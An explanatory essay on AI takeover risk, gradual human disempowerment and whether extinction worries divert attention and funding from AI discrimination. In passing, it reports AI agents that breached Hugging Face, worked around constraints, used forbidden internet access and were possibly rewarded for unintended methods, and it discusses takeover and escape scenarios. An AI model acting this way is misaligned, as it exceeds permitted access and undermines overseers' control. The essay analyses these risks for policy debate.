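The incident fell well short of a takeover. Wiblin points out that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome or aim for complete control. Christiano called the harm from this and similar events "very small-scale" in BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*. His argument depends on extrapolating to far more capable systems, which could do irreversible harm if trained in the same way on a wider range of tasks. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that Anthropic and Meta later made similar admissions, which makes his argument harder to dismiss than if only one careless company had had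 the problem.

### How likely two leading researchers think it is

In September, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In his November lecture he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" but gave no overall figure. He said the chance would be about even if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but he hopes it is much lower because they will not do that. This is compatible with his September estimates, since the even chance applies only to the most reckless course. He had also become more worried between September and November. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that his estimate of the chance that AI research would keep accelerating rose from one half to about two thirds in two months.

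Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has estimated a 10% to 20% risk that AI escapes human control and wipes out humanity. He had been telling people that AI might surpass them within ten years. In November, two days before he was due to brief the leaders of the 27 European Union countries, Hinton said he was terrified that Christiano was now talking about the next 18 months. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026), which reports this, also quotes Jensen Huang, the former head of the chip maker Nvidia, as saying that a 10% figure from Hinton was "not grounded on science".

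Huang has a point about the method. Christiano says that he has no quantitative model or set of comparable past events, and that any number is a subjective opinion. Hinton does not provide independent support, because his new alarm about timing comes from Christiano. Much of the relevant evidence is also private. Christiano said that three METR researchers had spent weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and reached a conclusion similar to his, but could not publish the results. However, sceptics who favour a lower number have no model either, and Christiano's opinion is better informed than most.

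### Rule by a few people

A small group would need AI to rule alone, and that AI would have to obey the group and be able to do the work of soldiers, police officers, analysts and officials. No ruler has had this before. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and these people can refuse an order, stand aside during an uprising or overthrow the government themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how automation would weaken these checks. Autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd that included their relatives, and mass surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it started.

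Aligning the systems with the group's wishes would make this easier. Preventing it depends on who has control. A country could keep humans in positions where their refusal matters, divide command of its AI systems among several institutions, or require systems that reject unlawful orders whoever gives them. But operators cannot fully control a system that refuses orders, and people who fear a misaligned takeover want to avoid that loss of control.

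### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues' main argument is that humans could be disempowered without a power-hungry AI or a dictator. They start by claiming that economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so neglecting people harms the systems too. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people.

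In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. The economy is mostly people making things for other people. When earlier machines took over particular tasks, workers moved to others. Calculators did the arithmetic, for example, but somebody still had to know what to calculate. AI that could do nearly all mental work would leave few jobs to move to. Firms that kept their human staff would lose to competitors that did not, because a human expert takes years to train and a company can copy software instantly. Governments also tax and regulate human labour much more heavily than AI. People would then have less reason to learn skills that AI might soon make worthless, which would make them even easier to replace. In the paper's simplified model, wages rise at first but collapse before automation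 is complete, so a few years of rising wages would not rule out a later collapse.

States depend on people for taxes and military service, which has given rulers a reason to educate them and extend their rights. Countries funded by oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares them to a government funded by taxes on AI companies. Elections could go on as before while politicians relied on AI to work out which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law meant.

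The least familiar argument concerns culture. Beliefs and customs have always needed people to hold them and pass them on, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems created and spread most ideas, an ideology could survive without human followers, and the harm it did to people would be less limited. Kulveit and colleagues compare a mild version of this future to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which in some ways produce more and reach further than ever but have little influence in the countries around them.

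One reply to the argument is that if AI takes most jobs, the state could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. This would solve the problem of poverty, but citizens who used to fund the state would depend on it just as it stopped needing them, and the companies could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, an essay that defends the argument, compares replies in which one part of society rescues another to a shell game. Each is reasonable by itself, but all of them shift the burden to another institution that is also coming to rely less on people.

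Disempowerment could begin before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, argues that workers will first have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could drift away from what people want while humans still do part of it.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today but have little say in what the economy produces or what the state does. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer meet their basic needs, perhaps because AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy, which could end in human extinction.

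"Gradual Disempowerment" proposes measuring how many major decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight of critical ones, taxing AI revenue, and building AI delegates that argue for people's interests. It acknowledges that such limits sacrifice some of AI's benefits, which gives companies and countries a reason to evade them, and that a country that holds back may fall behind one that doesn't. It says nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing disempowerment. It also argues that aligning each AI system with its owner would not be enough, because people could gradually lose influence even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

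### Objections to the gradual account

The most detailed criticism is *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* by Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power. He rejects the economic step of the argument. He argues that if people stop earning wages, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition gives firms a reason to let AI earn money without supervision, but no reason to let it keep the money. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages.

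David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, answered this kind of argument in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He pointed out that English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Suppose landowners hold 99% of a country's wealth and theirs grows by 3% a year, while the wealth of a new industry grows by 20%. After 30 years the landowners own about half. After 50 they own less than 5%, although they are more than four times as rich as at the start. But landowners can buy shares in the new industry, and Davidson expects AI to invest on its owners' behalf. The comparison is more worrying for the many people who live on their wages and have little to invest.

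Davidson also asks how the few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies would lose power. Truthful AI advisers could warn them, and the group would be small enough to reach a deal. He guesses that a future in which all humans lose power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is a good reason to doubt that everyone would lose power, but people outside that small group still could. If Davidson is right, gradual disempowerment mostly leads to rule by a few people, without a coup.

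Petr Jedlička, a philosopher in Prague, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the account is too passive. It includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Real people organise, and they act on what they expect as well as on what has happened. For example, depositors who believe a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička therefore expects major social conflict, which could slow, redirect or reverse the trend. *How to Count AIs* (2026) also points out that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

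Kulveit and colleagues explain why resistance might fail, but their explanation fits a late stage, when the state no longer needs workers and can predict unrest. Early on, workers can still put pressure on the state by striking. The outcome therefore depends a good deal on whether people resist while their labor is still needed, and prosperity in the early years would give them less reason to.

Davidson thinks well-aligned AI might govern better than selfish and often incompetent humans, so refusing to hand over decisions could be a grave mistake. That is hard to accept if self-government matters for its own sake, and even someone who accepted it would want to be very sure first that the AI was well aligned.

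### The argument for priority

People who put disempowerment first argue that the loss would be permanent and would fall on everyone. The Dutch government could compensate the students it had wrongly singled out, but after a permanent loss of control, no institution would have the power to compensate anyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in "Existential Risks" (2002) that trial and error, the usual way of making technology safe, does not work for a disaster that nobody can recover from, so people have to prevent it before they have seen it happen. Some researchers also count the interests of everyone who might live in the future, but the argument does not depend on them.

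The case for acting early is weaker for gradual disempowerment than for an AI takeover or an AI-enabled coup. Davidson points out that by the time a takeover or coup becomes apparent, it may be too late to respond, whereas people could watch gradual disempowerment unfold, understand it better and use AI to help them deal with it. This suggests leaving much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later. The paper on token taxes argues against waiting too long, at least with taxes on AI, because governments have to pass them while they still depend on their citizens enough to want to.

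Not everyone would lose power in every scenario. A misaligned takeover would disempower rich and poor alike, but rule by a few people would benefit those few, and gradual disempowerment might also benefit some people. In those cases the harm is a vast inequality of power, which seems much closer to the concerns of AI ethics.

### Do the systems work well enough to be dangerous?

In "The Fallacy of AI Functionality" (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three colleagues argued that debates about AI policy take for granted that the products work, when many fail at the task their makers advertise and injure people as a result. They wrote that worrying about a machine that pursues the wrong goal too effectively assumes the industry can get machines to pursue any stated goal at all.

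The objection that AI systems are too weak to matter was much stronger in 2022 and is no longer plausible. Christiano cites a test of real freelance jobs that take about ten hours each. According to Infobae, AI systems did fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and now do about 40%. He also said that AI brought more progress in mathematics in October 2026 than the previous decade had.

AI agents are still unreliable, since a contractor who botched 60% of jobs would not stay in business. How reassuring this is depends on how disempowerment would happen. An attacker can fail on almost every attempt and still succeed. If each of 700 agents had only a 1% chance of finding a way into a system, and their attempts were independent, the chance that at least one got in would be 99.9%. The agents at Hugging Face also shared what they found. In this kind of task, unreliability does not protect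 anyone, and an agent that misunderstands its instructions may be more dangerous than one that understands them.

Gradual disempowerment is different, because firms have a competitive reason to replace people only if AI does the work well enough. Raji and colleagues' point still applies here, and a 60% failure rate is a real obstacle, at least until it falls. But public agencies face less competition. The Dutch tax authority used a model to help decide families' benefits without good evidence that it worked, so people can lose influence over decisions even to a system that makes them badly.

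### Does talk of AI agency hide the people responsible?

AI ethics researchers also object to sentences in which an AI system decides, wants or escapes. Bender, Gebru and their co-authors did so in their reply to the 2023 pause letter. For example, when OpenAI wrote in its statement about Hugging Face that AI agents can now take "dangerous actions that no human directed", a reader could easily conclude that no human was to blame.

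Some commentators outside AI ethics share the concern. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that a widely read account made the agents sound too human, and calls the incident more a systems problem than an alignment problem. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said the model was doing what it was asked. *The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face* quotes him but disputes this, citing reports that agents had also worked around constraints in other internal tests.

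The best reply is that people can be responsible for what an agent does even when nobody instructed it. Dog owners are to blame if their dog bites a visitor, even though nobody told it to bite, because dogs act without being told and their owners have to control them. OpenAI's own findings point to plenty of human responsibility. Staff ran the tests with reduced safeguards and inadequate monitoring. In late May, more than a month before the attack, one team had noticed agents using the message board and gaining forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that some models had received rewards in training after using methods their developers never intended, which may have reinforced the behaviour. An inquiry that looked only for the person who gave the order would have found nobody and understated OpenAI's responsibility.

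The objection is stronger against the gradual account, which attributes the loss of human influence to incentives and competition, so that nobody in particular seems to have caused it. Jedlička similarly complains that this account treats technology as the main actor. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a new technology that opens a door, while people decide whether to go through. Kulveit and colleagues could accept that people make this choice, since all their proposals, including mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, require particular legislators and executives to act.

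## Does concern about disempowerment draw attention and money away from discrimination?

In October 2023, Joy Buolamwini, who carried out the *Gender Shades* study with Gebru, argued that people who play down existing harms by ranking hypothetical ones above them divert money and legislators' attention. Whether this happens is a factual question, separate from the charge that AI companies encourage it on purpose.

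The claim is that people who hear warnings about extinction or loss of control worry less about discrimination. Politicians then supposedly do less about it, funders spend less on it, and researchers move to whichever subject has the money. A shift in public opinion isn't strictly necessary, because a few experts can persuade a minister or a billionaire while the public pays no attention. A survey of the public therefore can't show what happened to budgets, and each step needs its own evidence.

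*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, assesses whether talk of extinction from AI caused the effects attributed to it and whether those effects reduced attention to present harms. For example, ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the AI hype and investment that critics attribute to extinction talk, and for the talk itself, since a product that impressed investors could also alarm researchers. Even if the talk did bring in investment, more money for AI companies does not necessarily mean less work on discrimination.

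Work on discrimination can receive a smaller share of spending even as it receives more money. For example, if spending on it rises from $10 million to $12 million while spending on catastrophic risk rises from $10 million to $100 million, its share of the total falls from half to about a tenth. Critics could fairly call that neglect, but to call it diversion they would have to show that some of the extra $90 million would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination.

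### What extinction headlines do to other worries

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how warnings about AI affect public concern. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024, and registered their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read five about present harms, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that tone would not vary between the groups.

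In the first study, 3,000 Americans then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this question might mix up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be. Their second study, of 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, asked separately how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how significant their impact would be if they happened. The third study asked 4,800 Americans all three questions.

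Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If these headlines distracted people from present harms, they should also have lowered the ratings for those harms.

| Rating of present harms | Study | Change after catastrophe headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
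| Capability (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so three or four would pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance alone. The adjusted P values account for this.

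Six of the seven changes are increases, although only the first is clearly distinguishable from zero. The one decrease, 0.42 in the second study, only narrowly misses the significance threshold even after adjustment, and people who believe the distraction claim can fairly cite it. But the third study tested for the same effect in a larger sample and found a small rise. Its unadjusted P value of 0.45 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40, which excludes a fall as large as 0.42.

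The two results differ by more than chance would usually produce, so a difference between the studies may explain the gap. Half the people in the second study were British, and each person in that study rated one statement of each kind, whereas people in the third study rated every statement. A small effect among British readers is therefore still possible.

The impact question may also be a crude measure. People in the third study rated the impact of catastrophic risks and present harms about the same, which would be surprising if they were seriously comparing human extinction with biased software.

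Participants saw only five headlines in one sitting, and by 2024 even the control group had lived through a year of stories about extinction, so the experiments measured the effect of adding a little more. The present harms also included misinformation and job losses, so the results are not about discrimination alone. More importantly, participants could give every problem a high rating, but money spent on one problem can't be spent on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to treat AI as human, similarly counts the experiments as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals, but treats the questions about funding, expertise and regulators' attention as still open.

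### How much attention extinction gets

Warnings about extinction would have to hold people's attention to crowd out concern about discrimination. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. Unlike the rating scales, this method forces people to choose. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

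The team are campaigners who think AI could cause human extinction and want the public to demand action. The result was partly unwelcome to them, but it supports their recommendation to campaign on everyday concerns instead. Their six themes did not include discrimination. The closest was inequality, which people also often picked as the least persuasive, although it did best among those aged 25 to 34. If another issue is distracting Americans from biased software, it is more likely to be their jobs or their children than human extinction.

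In a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, also reported by Trippenbach and colleagues, respondents ranked the use of AI low among their concerns, below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the statement of May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots. These findings predate the break-ins of July 2026 and Coxon's resignation, which may have made extinction a more familiar worry.

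Older search data also give little support to the distraction claim. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the spring of 2023, when extinction risk first got heavy coverage, but that could reflect growing interest in AI. In an early statistical model meant to adjust for this, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a rise of about 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, and with falls of about 0.1 in searches for "AI ethics" and 0.3 in searches for copyright. Other shared causes could still explain these figures, so they are weak evidence in either direction.

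A small survey also suggests that the two concerns may reinforce each other. Among its 82 participants, those who answered questions about AI safety first were more supportive of policies against AI bias. People who worried more about one problem also tended to worry more about the other. The sample is too small for firm conclusions, but the results justify a larger survey.

Discrimination also stayed in the news. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) sorted coverage of AI risks by the political leaning of American outlets. Discrimination and toxic content featured in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% from left-leaning ones, both higher than in outlets near the centre. These figures make it hard to argue that the subject was missing, but they have no earlier baseline, so they cannot show whether the share would have been higher without the extinction stories.

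### What officials did

Public opinion thus gives the distraction claim little support, but officials may respond to experts more than to voters. The first large test came in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement, when President Biden issued an executive order on AI. The order addressed bias, fraud, privacy and the loss of jobs, which suggests that fear of extinction had not led officials to neglect present harms. Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive".

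The British government's AI Safety Summit, held days later at Bletchley Park, fits the distraction claim better. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality together. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise bias and discrimination, which they thought existing international bodies and national governments could handle better. Their argument has some merit, because a country needs no treaty to stop its own tax authority from profiling parents, whereas an AI system that escaped human control would not be confined to one country. But the summit also led to new institutions, and its choice of subjects influenced what they would work on.

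Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would prioritise risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said in the release that the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said the focus had been on security from the start. If they were right, the institute was already doing little work on bias, and the announcement mainly ruled out such work in future.

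In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that the department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through work on AI assurance and the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a programme that supports new ways of reducing bias and discrimination. He gave no budget for either. He also warned that future risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Britain thus took bias off the institute's list and kept loss of control on it, which is what we would expect if the distraction claim were true.

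But the government's reasons were different. Kyle presented the change as a way to fight crime, protect national security and help the economy grow. Fortune (2025) noted that this closely matched the American government's call to be less risk-averse about AI, which is not what people who fear extinction were asking for.

Critics of the change also blamed the security agenda. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, said he was "deeply concerned". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported a worry that ministers were moving from safety to national security. The AI Now Institute (2025), which studies the power of technology companies, objected to the partnership with a defence laboratory and warned that security weaknesses in the newest AI models make them dangerous in military use.

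AI safety researchers had more influence over the International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley Park commissioned to summarise the science. The 2025 edition covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) left out all four and concentrated on "emerging risks", meaning risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It still covers some present harms, including fraud, sexual images made without consent, and effects on jobs.

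Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the report, signed the 2023 extinction statement. The writing group includes Tom Davidson, David Duvenaud and Raymond Douglas, who have all written about gradual disempowerment. Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, but the writers had full discretion over the content, so no government forced them to stop covering discrimination. This is the clearest case of people who fear loss of control running an official project that dropped the subject.

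Bengio's foreword gives two reasons for the report's narrower scope. Careful analysis is especially valuable where there is great uncertainty, and a narrower scope avoids repeating the work of others, including a new scientific panel at the United Nations. The first reason counts against covering discrimination, whose harms are well documented. The second is sound if the UN panel does cover discrimination, since a minister could then read both reports. A minister who reads only Bengio's report will learn about AI that evades human control but very little about AI that turns down a qualified applicant because of her race. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, whose work the review on anthropomorphism cites, call this kind of result a visibility gap.

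### Where the money went

Work on discrimination appears to be at a large disadvantage in funding. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety and gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026.

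Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the other large donors. Its entries add up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Many entries are guesses, and some money is counted twice because one fund gives to another, but the total has clearly grown very fast.

The nearest equivalent on the other side is Humanity AI, a fund that ten American foundations announced in October 2025. According to the MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten, they committed $500 million over five years. The money also has to cover education, democracy, work, security and the arts. In May 2026 the fund announced its first large round of grants, worth more than $18 million. The Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for several organisations, including AI Now and DAIR, the institute Gebru founded. Coefficient Giving's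 largest AI safety grant, to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, was $160 million, 320 times the size of each of those $500,000 grants.

These totals exaggerate the gap somewhat, because the foundations behind Humanity AI also make their own grants, and universities and governments fund research on discrimination too. No comparable bulletin totals this spending, but there would have to be a great deal of it to close the gap.

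A large funding gap does not prove that AI safety drew money away from work on discrimination. Coefficient Giving also funds global health and farm animal welfare. If its donors had never worried about AI, they would more likely have paid for malaria nets than for audits of hiring software. Its stated reasons for the increase are that very powerful AI may arrive soon and that new donors are likely to follow; it does not claim that discrimination matters less than it used to. The Ford and MacArthur foundations, which have long funded work on AI and justice, did not abandon that work for AI safety.

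Some grants to organisations that work on AI discrimination grew while the risk of extinction from AI was in the news. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years in 2021 and $1.33 million for three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. Its support for DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. These are only two organisations, and foundations may plan grants many months ahead, so the 2023 figures cannot show what happened afterwards. The creation of Humanity AI two years later suggests that funding continued.

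### The American cuts

Research on discrimination lost money in the United States because the federal government cancelled grants. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the country's university research, ended about 430 grants worth $328 million, according to Nextgov's *NSF cancels over 400 grants covering disinformation, deepfakes and STEM education* (2025). Many of the grants aimed to bring under-represented groups into science, and others concerned disinformation or deepfakes. One computer scientist lost a grant to study how AI tools could reduce bias in medical information. *Federal science cuts roil university labs*, in the Indianapolis Business Journal, describes the cuts as part of President Trump's campaign against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes.

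Only part of the $328 million was for work on AI, and the published totals do not show how much of that part concerned discrimination. The cuts also extended well beyond one agency. Science News' *See the alarming extent of NIH and NSF funding cuts in 2025* reports that by the end of 2025 the government had ended or frozen more than 3,800 grants from the NSF and the National Institutes of Health, with about $3 billion unspent. A government can cancel research for mentioning diversity without being concerned about rogue AI.

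That government was not listening to AI safety researchers either. Trump had revoked Biden's order in January 2025, removing its provisions on dangerous models as well as those on bias. Some writers who fear an AI takeover make the opposite complaint, that officials now associate the word "safety" with rules about bias and offensive speech and so refuse to hear about anything worse.

Hostility to both agendas explains the American events of 2025 fairly well, but not everything since. The NSF and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, now jointly run a programme called AI Forge, which offers universities about $1.5 million each for research on interpreting and controlling AI. In Britain, the AI Security Institute leads a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research, with backers including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. Governments have funded the parts of AI safety that resemble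 national security, but have not done the same for work on discrimination. AI safety researchers benefited from that preference, though there is no evidence in the official explanations that they created it.

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising inflated claims about AI, once accepted the distraction argument. When Hoes and Gilardi's paper appeared, he said he had been wrong and had changed his mind more than a year before. He thought that neither individuals nor the groups that lobby for new policy had been distracted. He also thought that advocates of safety and of ethics had often helped each other since Biden's order, though they were generally unwilling to work together. The later removal of bias as a topic from the International AI Safety Report is some evidence against his view.

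### The competition for researchers

Money can also draw researchers away from discrimination even if no foundation changes its priorities. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it supports to offer higher salaries to compete for the best people. BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers to AI safety, gives up to $200,000 to people switching to full-time work on AI safety or on preventing engineered pandemics. Someone who can test a hiring model for racial bias has many of the skills needed to test a chatbot for deception, and a young researcher with debts might reasonably choose the field with more jobs.

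The most plausible remaining form of the distraction claim is probably that funding for AI safety draws researchers away from work on discrimination. This could happen even if no one stops caring about discrimination, and even while the budget for that work grows, if the budget no longer pays enough to hire people. But the effect could be small, because the new money may mostly attract people who would otherwise have joined a technology company or studied something unrelated. Career records could distinguish these possibilities, unlike funding totals, if they showed how many people left research on discrimination for AI safety and whether anyone replaced them.

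## How the two sides weigh evidence, probability and justice

Someone who would rather fund audits of hiring software than research on AI takeover may think a takeover is very unlikely, or likely but decades away, or likely soon but impossible to prevent with money. Evidence could change any of these beliefs. But better forecasts would not settle the dispute if the person already accepts every forecast that AI safety researchers make and still holds that we owe more to people alive now than to people who may exist later, or more to those whom society already treats worst.

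Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, separate these empirical and normative disagreements and warn that people often mistake what they are arguing about. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded to Nick Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Two other researchers pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the danger in advance. They also describe a trade-off between certainty and extremity. Researchers who want well-understood problems tend to study current systems, while those who want to prevent the largest possible harms have to accept more speculation.

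### The expected-value comparison

The usual way to compare a large, improbable harm with a smaller, likelier one is to multiply:

Expected benefit per dollar = people affected × loss per person × reduction in probability ÷ cost

The third term is how much the money reduces the risk, which is different from the size of the risk. If there is a 15% chance of extinction and nothing can be done about it, spending money on it achieves nothing. If the chance is only 0.1% but a programme could halve it, the programme would save 4 million of the 8 billion people now alive in expectation, meaning on average across all possible outcomes. The programme would almost certainly save nobody, but it would have a small chance of saving everybody.

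Suppose a programme costs $100 million and cuts the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. It saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. If it cuts the risk by only 1 in 100 million, it saves 80 lives, at $1.25 million each.

To compare either result with work on discrimination, we need a common unit. American regulators put a price on preventing a death by studying how much people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying, or how much extra pay they demand to accept a slightly higher risk. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley give the Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 as $11.8 million. Suppose another $100 million would pay for audits with an even chance of sparing 50,000 families a loss of $40,000 each, an amount of the same order as the average compensation in the Dutch childcare affair.

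| Programme costing $100 million | People affected | Loss each | Reduction in probability | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, effective | 8 billion | $11.8 million | 1 in 100,000 | $9,440 |
| Extinction, barely effective | 8 billion | $11.8 million | 1 in 100 million | $9.44 |
| Discrimination | 50,000 families | $40,000 | 1 in 2 | $10 |

The audits do slightly better than the barely effective programme, but the effective one does almost a thousand times better than the audits. The audits and the research come out equal if the research reduces the danger by about 1 in 94 million. The ranking therefore depends on what the money can achieve, which nobody can look up. An auditor can count afterwards how many families kept their money, but if humanity survives the century, no one will be able to tell whether a given research grant reduced the danger by 1 in 100,000, by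 1 in 100 million, or not at all.

The table also counts every dollar lost as equally bad, though losing $40,000 matters far more to a parent who then loses her home than to a millionaire. It puts a price only on death, so a lasting loss of human control that left everybody alive would need another figure for the loss per person. People who disagree about the value of self-government will choose very different figures.

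### When only living people count

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley tested critics' common assumption that concern about extinction depends on caring about people who do not exist yet. They calculated the risk as an American government agency would. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and rely mainly on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. On those figures, an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

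They then consider a package of precautions against all three dangers, costing less than $400 billion over ten years. They assume that it lowers the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the official range, and with the highest discount rate regulators use for future benefits, the package is worth $646 billion. About $517 billion of this would go to Americans already alive, which still exceeds the cost. The larger figure also includes Americans born during the decade, but neither figure counts foreigners or later generations.

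The argument's weak point is its estimate that the package would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend the figure by asking readers to imagine a thousand worlds that fit our evidence, and to agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. This is only a plausible guess. The package is also mostly about pandemics, with at most $10 billion going to research on AI safety and governance. By the same arithmetic, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000. Many people would find a reduction that small easy to believe, though nobody can check it.

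Passing a cost-benefit test does not give a programme priority over others that pass. A government that applied the test consistently would fund both the catastrophe package and the audits in the table above, which return $10 for every dollar. But a charity with a fixed budget, or a minister with time for only one bill, has to choose between them.

### Adding people who do not exist yet

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority today, and strong longtermism holds that they matter most. The best-known defence of the strong view is *The case for strong longtermism*, by the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021). According to Thornley's *Summary* of the paper, if there is even a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years on Earth, with ten billion lives in each century, we should expect at least 100 trillion future people. When the possibility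 of space settlement or conscious digital minds is included, Greaves and MacAskill think any reasonable estimate is at least 10²⁴, or a trillion trillion.

With numbers like these, almost any reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs everything else. In their example, a $250 billion programme against pandemics cuts the risk of extinction over the next century by about 1 in 2.2 million. They calculate that it produces around 200 million extra lives for every $100, whereas the best charities that help people now save about 0.025. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, though, the same cut saves about 3,600 lives, at almost $70 million each. (A real programme would also prevent smaller pandemics, and might be worth the money for that reason.) So how much a programme reduces the risk determines whether the conclusion depends on counting future people.

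Greaves and MacAskill anticipate the objection that failing to create happy people harms nobody, even if 10²⁴ possible people never exist. They reply that we can also influence how good the future is for whoever lives in it, for instance by ensuring that a superintelligent AI has the right values, and that this should matter on any plausible moral view. Their reply applies better to disempowerment than to extinction, because disempowered people might exist for a very long time.

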